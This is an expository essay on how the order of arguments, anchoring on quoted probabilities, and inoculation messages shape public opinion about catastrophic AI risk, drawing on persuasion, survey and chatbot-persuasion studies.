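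The evidence that reading affected final opinions is weaker. Once the researchers controlled for opinions after the first session, the balance of articles participants chose in the third session had only a small, marginally significant relationship with their final opinions. Participants chose their articles rather than being randomly assigned them, so those who chose one-sided articles might have kept their opinions anyway.

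Across the two middle sessions, people with free choice who had started with the favourable frame read about two more favourable articles than unfavourable ones, and those who had started with the unfavourable frame read about one and a half more unfavourable articles than favourable ones. The repetition group had to read eight articles on the same side, yet the order effect was nearly as large with free choice. Perhaps an article hardens an opinion more when a person picks it, or perhaps eight articles harden it little more than two do.

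People who had read both sides in the first session later read about equally from each. Their certainty rose from 3.42 to 4.10, while their average opinion hardly moved. Reading can apparently make people more certain of a moderate opinion as well as a one-sided one. The study didn't test whether these people would then have resisted a one-sided message, because the researchers gave them only non-political articles in the last session.

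Reading also seems to have reduced interest in reading more. At the end, the researchers offered to email participants further information about health plans. People who had started with one frame and then either browsed or seen that frame repeated were less likely than the control group to give their email address, and participants who were more certain tended to be less interested. This resembles the early stopping that Rabin and Schrag describe.

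A small study of a real election found some sign that the same thing happens over months. In May 2010, 48 voters in an Illinois congressional district viewed a version of either the Democratic or the Republican candidate's website. By October, 57% of those who had seen the Democrat's site said they had looked for more information about her, compared with 24% of those who had seen the Republican's. In the same two groups, 9% and 68% said they had looked for more information about the Republican. Voters who had sought more information about the candidate they saw first also changed their minds less. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the sample was small and the self-reports covered five months.

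### New technologies

Health care and the Patriot Act were familiar subjects with well-known partisan sides. In *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies*, Druckman and Toby Bolsen (2011) studied opinions about genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes, microscopic tubes of carbon with possible uses in energy and uncertain effects on health. Many people had not yet formed an opinion on these subjects. This is the closest match to AI among these experiments, because people had to judge a technology whose long-term effects nobody could yet observe.

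An argument that cited factual evidence moved opinion little more than a similar argument without it. Factual knowledge influenced opinion no more than background factors such as people's values.

In the same study, participants received more information about genetically modified food roughly ten days after they had formed an opinion of it. Some of it was favourable, some unfavourable, and some fairly neutral. Supporters rated the favourable information as stronger than the unfavourable, and tended to read the neutral information as support for the technology. Opponents did the reverse. This is close to the misreading in Rabin and Schrag's model.

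For AI risk, the finding about neutral information may be the most relevant. Either side can claim much of the evidence as support. When a company reports that its model misbehaved in a test, a worried reader may see a warning sign, while a sceptic may see a fault that engineers caught in time. If people had already formed opinions of AI the way these participants had of genetically modified food, the report could leave both readers more confident in their views.

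People's early opinions in the study also reflected what they already valued, so it doesn't show that the first argument about a technology always wins. Someone who distrusts large food companies may dislike genetically modified food from the start and discount favourable evidence for the same reason.

### Later messages can still persuade

Recent experiments with AI chatbots suggest that first opinions are not fixed. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. The study was about their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. After four weeks of normal use, some participants got a version instructed to argue quietly against their existing view whenever the conversation allowed it. Others used the normal version for eight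 more weeks, and some of them then had one conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

Support for a $1,500 monthly payment moved by about 1 percentage point after eight weeks of covert argument (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a fuller three-question scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant, and the open effect was 0.36.

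The covert group got far less repetition than participants in the health care experiment, who read eight full articles. This may explain the apparent conflict with that experiment, where repetition was powerful. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic. Participants averaged between two and three conversations that mentioned it, with a median of 54 words per conversation in the sentences naming it. Multiplying these figures gives perhaps 100 to 160 words over eight weeks, compared with 212 in the one open conversation.

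More mentions didn't seem to shift opinions much either. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings later had about 1.9 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.8 for the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys also showed no build-up over time. A passing remark in a conversation about something else probably gives people little reason to form or revise a judgment.

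Neither part of the experiment compared two orders of argument, but the open conversation shows that a late message can move people who already have a view, at least briefly. Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately afterwards, when Miller and Campbell's results suggest the latest message should be strongest. An earlier test on the same platform gives some idea of how long such effects last. Participants discussed social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably, and their attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later the effect was 0.101, about 60% of its original size.

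A later message can also undo an earlier one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When the researchers told the model to argue for the theory, belief rose substantially, but later corrections reversed the increase. The conditions for primacy were largely absent, because participants began unsure and did not have weeks to read in support of their new belief.

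Talking with an AI may also leave people with weaker opinions than reading articles does. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations about housing, immigration and economic policy in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken each person's stated view. People became less confident in their views for up to 21 days, and there was no evidence that trying to strengthen their views worked. In the health care experiment, by contrast, reading made people more certain. If people increasingly follow up a first argument by talking to a chatbot instead of choosing among headlines, the process that protected the first frame could weaken. No experiment here directly compared talking to a chatbot with choosing among headlines, and the result would depend on what the chatbot says and how people question it.

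### Which conditions hold for AI risk

When two opposing messages are far apart in time, the later one tends to have more influence, especially if people are asked for their opinion soon after hearing it. Both conditions are usually present in public debate about AI. People may hear a warning and a rebuttal months apart, and pollsters tend to ask about AI when it is in the news, as Public First did within days of the warnings in September 2026. Such polls will tend to exaggerate the lasting influence of whatever people have just heard.

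The last argument is also more likely to win when opinions are weak. In 2023, Rethink Priorities suspected that many people were making up their views on AI and extinction as they answered. Far more people have heard of the subject since, and some have surely formed firm opinions, but people can hear about a danger often without thinking it through. Someone who has never worked out why they do or don't find AI alarming has little basis for resisting the next article they read.

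The conditions that favour primacy apply most clearly to people who take an active interest in AI risk. These people are more likely to evaluate arguments as they read and to look for more. The slant of headlines about AI is often obvious, and much of the evidence is ambiguous enough to fit an existing view. Taking a side in public should strengthen primacy, as it did in Hovland's experiment.

Evidence from elections suggests the same division between interested people and everyone else. Druckman and colleagues describe a field experiment early in a race for governor of Texas, when few voters had much reason to look for further information. The effects of television advertisements disappeared quickly. In a study of a presidential campaign, the effects of advertisements also faded fast, except among the best-informed voters.

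The size of the interested group is harder to estimate. In the health care experiment, people had 15 minutes at a computer and nothing to do but read. Even so, of the more than eight articles they opened per session, only about one used either of the two main health care frames. At home they could have closed the page. Velez and colleagues found that only 1.8% of conversations on their platform concerned economic problems, even though they paid participants to keep using it. Most people who hear one argument about AI catastrophe probably don't look for another that week.

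Repetition may make up for some of that lack of interest, because it needs no effort from the reader. A person whose newspaper or favourite podcast keeps returning to the same argument is in much the same position as the repetition group. The first argument matters to them mainly because its source keeps repeating it, and they might well change their mind if they changed sources. Where both sides compete for the same audience at the same time, as they did after Jacob Coxon's resignation, their messages are more likely to cancel out.

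For most of the public, the last argument probably has more influence than the first, or the effects of both fade. The first argument is more likely to have a lasting advantage among the minority who evaluate it, follow it up and take a side. An experiment on AI risk could detect this advantage only if it let people choose what to read between the two messages and recorded their choices.

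## How a first number shapes estimates of AI risk

Many people first hear about catastrophic AI risk as a number without an argument. For example, someone who heard in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction above 10% may not have heard his reasons. Numbers should be considered separately from arguments because a number can anchor people's estimates even when they know it is meaningless.

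### The wheel experiment

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the standard demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 in front of each participant, rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. The participant said whether African countries made up a higher or lower percentage of United Nations members than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

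Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman later proposed a measure of the effect, the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means people ignored the anchor, and an index of 1 means their estimates moved as far apart as the anchors did. Jacowitz and Kahneman found an average of 0.49 across 15 questions about quantities such as the height of Mount Everest.

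The index can understate anchoring when probabilities are very small. Suppose one group sees an anchor of 1% and gives a median estimate of 0.1%, while another sees 0.0001% and gives a median of 0.001%. The ordinary index is about 0.10, which looks minor, although the medians differ by a factor of 100. On a logarithmic scale, which counts factors of ten, the anchors are four steps apart and the medians two, so the index is 0.5. Researchers measuring anchoring in extinction estimates should probably report the logarithmic version.

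### Why anchors work

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor, adjust in the right direction and stop too soon. This seems to fit cases when people come up with the starting point themselves. For example, many Americans who are asked when George Washington became president start at 1776, know the answer must be later, and move forward until they reach a year that sounds plausible. The explanation fits the wheel experiment less well, because people have no reason to start from a random number.

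Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed that the comparison itself changes what comes to mind. To decide whether a figure might be as high as 65, people look for reasons why it could be, and those reasons are still fresh when they make their own estimate. In one experiment, Mussweiler and Strack asked whether the average German car cost more or less than a given price. Participants were quicker to recognise words associated with expensive cars after seeing a high price, and words associated with cheap cars after seeing a low one.

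Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argued in 2012 that an anchor can change how people use a scale without changing what they believe about the thing they are judging. People who had just estimated a wolf's weight in pounds gave lower estimates for a giraffe. In Frederick and Mochon's account, 1,000 pounds seemed heavier to people who had just thought about a wolf, but they still imagined a giraffe of the same size. Other researchers dispute how much anchoring this explains, and more than one process may be involved.

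For AI risk, it matters a lot which explanation is right. If hearing "10%" brings to mind ways AI could go wrong, it changes what a person believes and could affect their vote. If it only changes which number feels like "a small but real chance", it will change the person's answer to a pollster but little else.

### Replication and duration

Anchoring has replicated better than many well-known findings in psychology. In 2014, research groups in the Many Labs project repeated four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. All four produced large effects.

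The effect is much less reliable when nobody asks people to consider the number. A 2008 study suggested that background numbers, such as one in a restaurant's name, could shift estimates, but David Shanks and colleagues found no convincing effect when they repeated the work on a larger scale in 2020. A probability of doom that people scroll past in a headline is therefore a weaker anchor than one an interviewer asks a guest to agree or disagree with.

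The effect of an anchor can also last. Mussweiler found in 2001 that comparing a quantity with a high or low number still affected people's estimates a week later. Kevin Blankenship and colleagues reported in 2008 that the effect lasted a week when people had been able to think about the question, but faded when a second task had kept them busy. This fits Chong and Druckman's finding that first opinions lasted among people who evaluated what they read.

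None of these experiments varied the order of the figures, so they don't show whether someone who hears 10% one month and 0.1% the next stays closer to the first figure.

### The public surveys of 2022

The most dramatic evidence on estimates of AI risk comes from surveys attached to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts (Morris, 2023, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*). Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, nearly all about events a few months or years away. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained.

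The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, most of them in Britain and the United States, and asked for percentages. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters, 5% among the graduates and 6% among the experts. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38%, 2% and 3%.

The researchers then went back to members of the same sample with a different kind of question. They showed ten examples of events with known probabilities, including:

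- a coin landing on tails (1 in 2)
- a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000)
- a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million)

Participants then filled in the X in a "1 in X" chance of each outcome. The table gives the medians from both surveys.

| Outcome by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X" after examples | Ratio of the two answers |
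|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

People who repeat this result sometimes mix two outcomes by comparing the 5% with the 1 in 30 million. Answers about the same outcome still differ by nearly six orders of magnitude, so a government could not use both to decide how much to spend on the risk. With a world population of 8 billion, a 2% chance of extinction corresponds to 160 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 30 million corresponds to about 270. At 2%, extinction by AI is 6,000 times as likely as one person's death by lightning, while at 1 in 30 million it is a hundredth as likely.

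The median for AI was a similar share of the median for all causes in both surveys, two fifths in the percentage survey and half in the other. This comparison is rough, because the ratio of two medians can differ from the typical person's ratio. But it suggests that people had a fairly steady sense of how AI compared with other dangers and almost no fixed sense of what number to attach to it. Frederick and Mochon's account would predict roughly this pattern.

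### Format and examples changed together

This design cannot establish that anchoring caused the whole gap. Participants saw very small numbers and then gave very small numbers, but the second survey differed from the first in its response format and examples, and its participants had already answered once. Any of these differences could have lowered the estimates.

The examples probably partly shaped participants' answers. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up that kept the format but removed the lowest examples. Several participants chose the lowest probability still listed. Karger suggested that these people may be very poor judges of small probabilities, or that they may choose the lowest number on whatever list they see to show that they consider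 the risk very low. If the second explanation is right, answering "1 in 10 million" is closer to saying "very low" than to giving a numerical estimate.

The format of the estimate could matter too. Most people see percentages in elections and weather forecasts, where values usually fall between about 5 and 95, and see "1 in X" in lotteries and freak accidents. Psychologists have also found that a risk of "1 in 50" feels larger than an equal risk of "20 in 1,000". If "1 in 1,000" similarly feels larger than 0.1%, people would need to give a smaller probability in the "1 in X" format to express the same mild worry.

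The percentage survey isn't a neutral baseline either, because questionnaires in percentages often contain their own reference points. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public about whether AI could have experiences, explained its scale by describing what 0%, 50% and 100% mean, along with answers above and below 50%. Those instructions are clear and sensible, but they give no specific example between 0% and 50%, where most people would place a catastrophe. Morris adds that people commonly treat tiny probabilities as zero in ordinary life but overweight them when asked to think about them. Asking for a percentage may therefore itself push answers up, so what the graduates believed could lie between the two medians or outside them.

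A researcher could separate the effect of the examples from that of the answer format by randomly assigning people to four groups. Two groups would answer as a percentage and two as "1 in X", with one group in each format seeing the examples. Each person would answer only once. If the examples matter, people who see them should give lower estimates in both formats. If the format matters, people answering as "1 in X" should give lower estimates even without the examples.

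In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute proposed giving forecasters a comparison value, such as the risk of being struck by lightning, and asking whether their own estimate was higher or lower. This may help people estimate a small probability, but Tversky and Kahneman used the same procedure to create anchoring. Researchers who use it would need to give different people different comparison values and check that their estimates are similar.

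By September 2024, Pavel Atanasov was leading a larger experiment. Karger said some ways of asking seemed to produce more accurate forecasts of unlikely events, but the team had only a few hundred people's answers and the pattern might not hold. The experiment can measure accuracy because it uses events with known rates, such as deaths from bee stings. Applying the best method to AI would require assuming that people who can accurately express the risk of dying from a bee sting can do the same for an event that has never happened.

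### Wording effects among AI researchers

People who know a subject well should be harder to sway, because they already have views on it. The best evidence on this comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023. It gave different wordings of the same question to random subsets of its 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences and journals.

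One group gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. Another group gave a median probability of 10% that human inability to control advanced AI systems would cause the same outcome. Inability to control AI is only one way that AI advances could lead to that outcome, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. However, most respondents answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

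The wording had a larger effect on dates. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, they gave a 50% chance by 2116, which is 69 years later, even though an occupation is hard to distinguish from the tasks that make it up.

Grace and colleagues also randomised whether respondents gave the probability of a milestone by a set year or the year by which it would reach a set probability. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which compared a panel of researchers' answers from 2016 and 2019, shows why that precaution is necessary. The panel's forecasts differed between the two surveys when the questions fixed the years (p = 0.03), but showed no sign of a change when the questions fixed the probabilities (p = 0.86). A journalist who saw only one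 version could have reported either that experts had changed their minds or that they had not, depending on the version. The two p-values don't prove that the framings gave different results, since the answers to one may have been noisier.

Grace's group ran another wave of its survey in 2024. In July 2025, Grace wrote that the results should be out soon, in reply to AlexChalk's question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024* (2025).

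Answers differed by a factor of two among researchers and 600,000 among graduates, but these figures aren't directly comparable because Grace's survey did not ask researchers to fill in "1 in X" after reading about lightning. The format might have affected experts in the tournament less than the public, and superforecasters less still, because they work with probabilities all the time. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely moved either group, so these people were not inventing their views on the spot. But a person can firmly believe that a risk is small and still be unsure whether "small" means 1% or 0.001%. Even if the experts' answers fell by only a factor of a thousand in the other format, their median for AI would drop from 3% to 0.003%.

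### Direction is steadier than size

Other questions about AI get much more consistent answers. Roser compared five surveys that asked Americans for their general view of AI in different words, and all five found more people negative than positive. The wording did affect the size of each group. When a survey offers a middle answer, many people choose it and few choose the positive one. In Pew's survey, 37% chose the middle answer and only 9% the positive one. The positive share was also 9% in Gallup's.

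To answer these questions, people only need to know which way they lean. To give a probability, they must also convert a feeling into a number, which most people have never practised for events rarer than about 1 in 100. Roser's surveys asked about AI in general, not extinction, so they don't show whether the public's true estimate of catastrophic risk is closer to 2% or to 1 in 30 million. They do suggest that communicators can trust polls about the direction of opinion more than polls that report an average probability of doom.

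Anchoring on a high first number could raise a person's stated probability of an AI catastrophe tenfold without changing whether they worry more about AI than about nuclear war. Researchers who recorded only the probability would then report a large effect on belief.

### What a quoted 10% tells a listener

A quoted probability can be evidence as well as an anchor. Suppose a researcher has a 0.6 probability of publicly giving a figure of 10% or more if the danger is real, and a 0.3 probability if it is not. The statement has a likelihood ratio of 2, so a listener who started at 2% should move to about 3.9%. Another listener who started at 2% might learn nothing from the figure but still drift a quarter of the way toward 10%, reaching 4%. Their final estimates would be almost identical, although only the first listener weighed the figure as evidence.

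A figure is stronger evidence when the speaker knows the subject and would have given a different figure had the evidence been different. When an expert in the tournament cited the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. Ord had studied the subject for years, so his estimates were some evidence, but a listener would have learned much more from the reasons behind them.

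A single estimate is also weak evidence because informed people disagree so widely. Apart from two much lower answers, the tournament's 29 AI experts gave probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2100 that ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. The figure that reaches the public therefore depends heavily on which expert a journalist calls, and also on who is willing to give one. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics among AI researchers, has declined to name a probability and says that AI is less likely than an asteroid to cause extinction. If other sceptics also decline, the published figures will be higher than the average expert opinion.

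Speakers and listeners may also attach different meanings to a number. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan answered as an optimist and put the chance at about 15%, a figure many listeners would find terrifying.

People also often repeat figures without the question that produced them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026 the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm from AI by 2050. Major harm meant at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, which is far below extinction. The institute first presented another result as a 23% probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts had predicted what share of their own panel would later say that a rapid scenario had come closest to the truth. According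 to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after a reader complained.

People find a forecast less credible when it states a low probability than when it states the equivalent high one. In *Low Probability, Low Credibility*, Neto, Lewis and Caviola (2023) asked people to judge a doctor's statement that a patient had a 9% chance of dying within five years, or a 91% chance of surviving. An expert who warns of a 10% chance of disaster may therefore sound less sure of the facts than one who says that humanity will probably be fine, even if both hold the same view.

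Breaking a risk into parts can also lower people's estimates of the total. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) examines the finding that people judge an outcome less likely after they learn the probability of each separate route to it. For example, five mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe with a 2% chance each add up to 10%, but a reader who sees only the separate figures may give an estimate nearer 2%. Ingendahl and colleagues reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers had produced much of the effect. People who argue that several routes lead to AI catastrophe should perhaps still state the total probability.

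### An experiment that could tell information from anchoring

A researcher could test how much of a quoted figure's influence is anchoring by showing people the same numbers with and without a reason to believe them. Some participants would see a random number generator produce 10% or 0.1%, say whether they thought the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was higher or lower, and then give their own estimate. Others would answer the same questions after being told that the figure came from real forecasters. The researcher would not have to deceive anyone, because informed people have given estimates at both levels. A control group would see no number.

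Suppose the random figures lead to medians of 6% and 4%, while the attributed ones lead to 8% and 3%. The ordinary anchoring index is then 2 ÷ 9.9, or about 0.20, for the random figures and 5 ÷ 9.9, or about 0.51, for the attributed ones. The 0.20 measures the effect of a number that carries no information, and the remaining 0.31 comes from participants' belief that the forecasters know something. That belief could still be mistaken, so a further comparison would vary the forecasters' track records. People who treat the figure as evidence should change their estimates more for a forecaster with a good record than for one with a poor record.

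The researcher should also ask questions that don't ask for a probability, such as how AI ranks among other dangers and how much public money should go to preventing each. If a high number raises people's probability estimates but changes neither the ranking nor the spending, it has probably changed only how they use the probability scale. If all three move together, it has changed what they believe.

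Finally, two more groups would see both attributed figures, one with 10% first and the other with 0.1% first, and would answer again some weeks later. This would test whether the first number people see influences their estimates more than the second.

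## How inoculation builds resistance to later arguments, and how long it lasts

An argument or a number can gain influence by being heard first, but inoculation deliberately prepares people to resist arguments they will hear later. The psychologists William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first inoculation experiment in 1961 and borrowed the name from medicine. A weakened virus prepares the body to fight the real one, and they thought a weakened argument against a belief might prepare people to resist stronger ones.

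### Beliefs that nobody had attacked

McGuire thought that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding opposing arguments. This leaves them confident in their beliefs but unpractised at defending them, like someone raised in a germ-free room who has never fought an infection. The problem should be worst for beliefs that nearly everyone shares and nobody questions, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth after every meal if possible. McGuire called these beliefs cultural truisms.

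McGuire and Papageorgis tested two ways of defending such beliefs. A supportive defence gave reasons why the belief was true. A refutational defence mentioned a few arguments against the belief and explained why they were wrong. A few days later, students read a strong attack on the belief and rated how true it was on a 15-point scale.

Belief averaged 12.62 without any attack and 6.64 after an attack with no earlier defence. The supportive defence barely helped, with an average of 7.39, but the refutational defence kept the average at 10.33.

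In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities. They used two truisms, one about the benefits of antibiotics and one about the importance of investing in education. Students rated their beliefs at the end of the first session and again after reading the attack two to seven days later.

| Message in the first session | Belief before the attack | Belief after the attack | Loss |
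|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |
| Supportive | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| Refutational | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |

The refutational message reduced the loss by 37% compared with no message. But the inoculated students began slightly lower, perhaps because they had just read some objections, so they finished only 0.6 points above students who had received no defence. Inoculation clearly protected the belief about education, but for antibiotics the losses with and without it (1.06 and 1.40) were too close to tell apart.

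A supportive message can look more effective than it is. Students who read one were the most confident before the attack, so a campaigner who measured opinion at that point would have chosen the supportive message. After the attack, those students were almost level with students who had read nothing.

### From warning to prepared reply

In the standard account, inoculation begins when people realise that someone may challenge their belief. Researchers call this realisation "threat". An explicit warning can prompt it, and so can seeing an unexpected objection. McGuire began his refutational messages by telling students that the belief was obviously true but that one occasionally heard misguided attacks on it.

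The reader then sees a weakened objection and a reply to it. For the truism that everyone should see a doctor once a year, one message presented the objection that so many check-ups would overwhelm medical facilities, then answered it in detail. This gives the reader one reply and a reason to think of others. When the reader later meets a stronger version of the objection, they can recall that reply or use the practice to build a new one.

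Psychologists have long assumed that warning people about a persuasive message helps them resist it. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, point out that experimenters usually avoid telling participants that a persuasive message is coming, partly so that it will change their attitudes as much as possible. But feeling threatened does not guarantee resistance. In *Inoculating Resolve* (2022), researchers used inoculation messages to try to protect people's commitment to their New Year's resolutions. The messages made people feel the threat but did not protect their attitudes, confidence or intention to keep the resolution.

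There is better evidence for the role of practice in arguing back. Parker, Rains and Ivanov (2016), in *Examining the “Blanket of Protection” Conferred by Inoculation*, tested whether inoculating people on one topic would also protect their attitudes on three topics the message had not mentioned. It protected attitudes on two of them, and the main reason seemed to be that inoculated people argued more with the later attacks. A memorised reply could not have helped much on an unrelated topic, so people probably also learned to read more critically.

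### Types of inoculation

In passive inoculation, people read or watch a refutation that someone else prepared. In active inoculation, they produce some of the material themselves, for example by writing a reply or playing a game. McGuire and Papageorgis used both reading and writing, and according to Fransen and colleagues, the average results were about the same.

Inoculation can target either a particular claim or a manipulative technique. A message about a claim might explain that a widely shared quotation from an AI researcher is fake. A message about a technique might show how writers use fake experts, so that readers can spot them on any subject. The online game *Bad News* takes the second approach. Players pose as creators of fake news on a simulated social network and use six common misinformation techniques, such as stirring up division or inventing conspiracies.

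Technique training applies to more topics, but it departs from McGuire's original idea. Fransen and colleagues argue that McGuire's method strengthens a belief by prompting people to think of reasons for it, while technique training teaches them to recognise a suspect message. A person might recognise that an article is manipulative and still come to believe its conclusion. The success of *Bad News* and similar programmes is therefore not direct evidence for McGuire's theory.

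Some people also use "prebunking" for warnings and labels that refute nothing, as *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (2026) notes. A "disputed" label above an article may make readers cautious, but it doesn't give them a reply to the article's claims.

### Arguments that the message did not answer

Nobody can refute every objection in advance, so the value of inoculation depends partly on whether it protects against new ones. *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) reports a follow-up experiment in which 168 students received defences of and attacks on four health truisms in a single session. Average belief was 12.44 with no attack and 9.94 after an attack with no defence.

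When the attack used the same objections that the defence had refuted, belief stayed at about 12.2, almost as high as with no attack. New objections lowered it to about 9.8, so the refutation had given no protection against them. Supportive arguments did little by themselves, but adding them to the refutation prevented most of this drop. Students who received both averaged 11.87 after familiar objections and 11.47 after new ones.

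McGuire proposed that the refutation shows people that their belief is vulnerable, which makes them want reasons to hold it, and that the supportive message provides those reasons. Two earlier experiments, including one by Papageorgis and McGuire, had found that refutation alone protected beliefs against new objections. In those studies the attack came two days or a week later, and McGuire suspected that students had used the time to think of supporting reasons themselves.

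### What an average effect of 0.43 means

In 2010, John Banas and Stephen Rains combined the results of 54 tests in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory*. Compared with no message, inoculation had an average effect of d = 0.43. This means that the two groups' averages differed by 0.43 standard deviations, on average across the tests. The standard deviation measures how widely individuals' scores are spread. On a 100-point attitude scale with a standard deviation of 20, the difference would be 8.6 points.

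If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, and half of the people without inoculation still score above some level after an attack, then about 67% of inoculated people would score above that level. A randomly chosen inoculated person would score higher than a randomly chosen person without inoculation about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if inoculation did nothing. That difference could matter in a close referendum, but most inoculated people would respond to the attack much as they would have without it.

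The average advantage over a supportive message was about half as large, at roughly 0.22. This is the stricter test of McGuire's theory because it measures what refutation adds to giving people reasons for their belief. According to Fransen and colleagues, only about half of the studies in the meta-analysis included this comparison.

The meta-analysis did not include McGuire's experiments because he had published too few statistical details. Fransen and colleagues' estimates imply that the 1961 experiment had an effect of about 0.86 compared with no defence, and that their replication had an effect of about 0.42. The original result was probably unusually large, and 0.4 is a more sensible effect to expect from a carefully written message about a belief people already hold.

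Banas and Rains found that, on average, inoculation protected people against new objections about as well as against familiar ones, which gives some support to McGuire's account of new arguments. But they found no significant increase in resistance when people felt more threatened, and protection weakened when the attack came more than about two weeks after the inoculation.

### Measured decay

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) measured the decay more directly in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. Their five experiments, with a total of 11,759 Americans, tested inoculation through text, a game and videos.

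The text experiment used a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans are causing global warming. Participants estimated the percentage of climate scientists who had concluded that humans are the cause (the correct answer is 97%). The average estimate fell from 84.3% to 79.5% among people who saw only the petition, but rose from 84.7% to 92.1% among those who read the inoculation first.

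In the game experiment, participants played *Bad News* and then rated the reliability of misleading social media posts. In the video experiments, participants watched a short clip about emotionally manipulative language and then tried to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones. The table gives each effect compared with a control group, in units of d. The video figures come from the last and most detailed of the three video experiments.

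| Format | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Video | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The columns are more informative than the rows because each format had a different test. A person who has just read about the scientific consensus can easily estimate it, while someone who has watched a video about emotional language must apply the lesson to unfamiliar posts. The text inoculation also stated the consensus, so part of its effect probably came from people learning that fact. People who played the game may have given misleading posts lower ratings out of general distrust as well as better judgment.

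The text inoculation lost about half of its effect in the first eight days. After 29 days the effect was still 0.28, but it would have fallen to about 0.06 if it had kept halving at that rate. People forgot quickly at first and then more slowly, which is the pattern Miller and Campbell used to explain primacy and recency. The 29-day estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.47), and a Bayesian analysis found only weak evidence that any effect remained.

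The game result is also uncertain, because dropouts left an average of 135 participants per group instead of the planned 220. The effect had faded a great deal after nine days, but it could have been anywhere from zero to 0.5, so the experiment can't show that it had disappeared.

These results are evidence against McGuire's older idea that inoculation grows stronger for several days as people build up their defences. He proposed this mainly for new objections, whereas the text experiment used the claim that the message had already refuted. But the game experiment tested people on new material, and its effect had also weakened by the ninth day.

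The long-term figures for all three formats come only from participants who stayed in the study. About half of the participants in the text and game experiments dropped out before the 29-day test, as did 60% in the last video experiment. Dropout was similar across groups, so it probably didn't create the effects. But people who return for a third survey may also pay more attention to the first, so the protection may fade sooner among ordinary viewers.

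### Memory and booster doses

Maertens and colleagues studied whether inoculation fades because people forget the content or because they lose the motivation to defend themselves. They tested memory with 12 questions about the original message and asked people how motivated they were to resist misinformation. People who remembered more resisted misinformation better, and memory generally predicted resistance much better than motivation did. Motivation seemed to help partly by improving memory.

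That pattern alone doesn't prove that memory causes resistance, because attentive people may both remember more and judge posts more carefully. The booster experiments are better evidence because the researchers assigned boosters at random.

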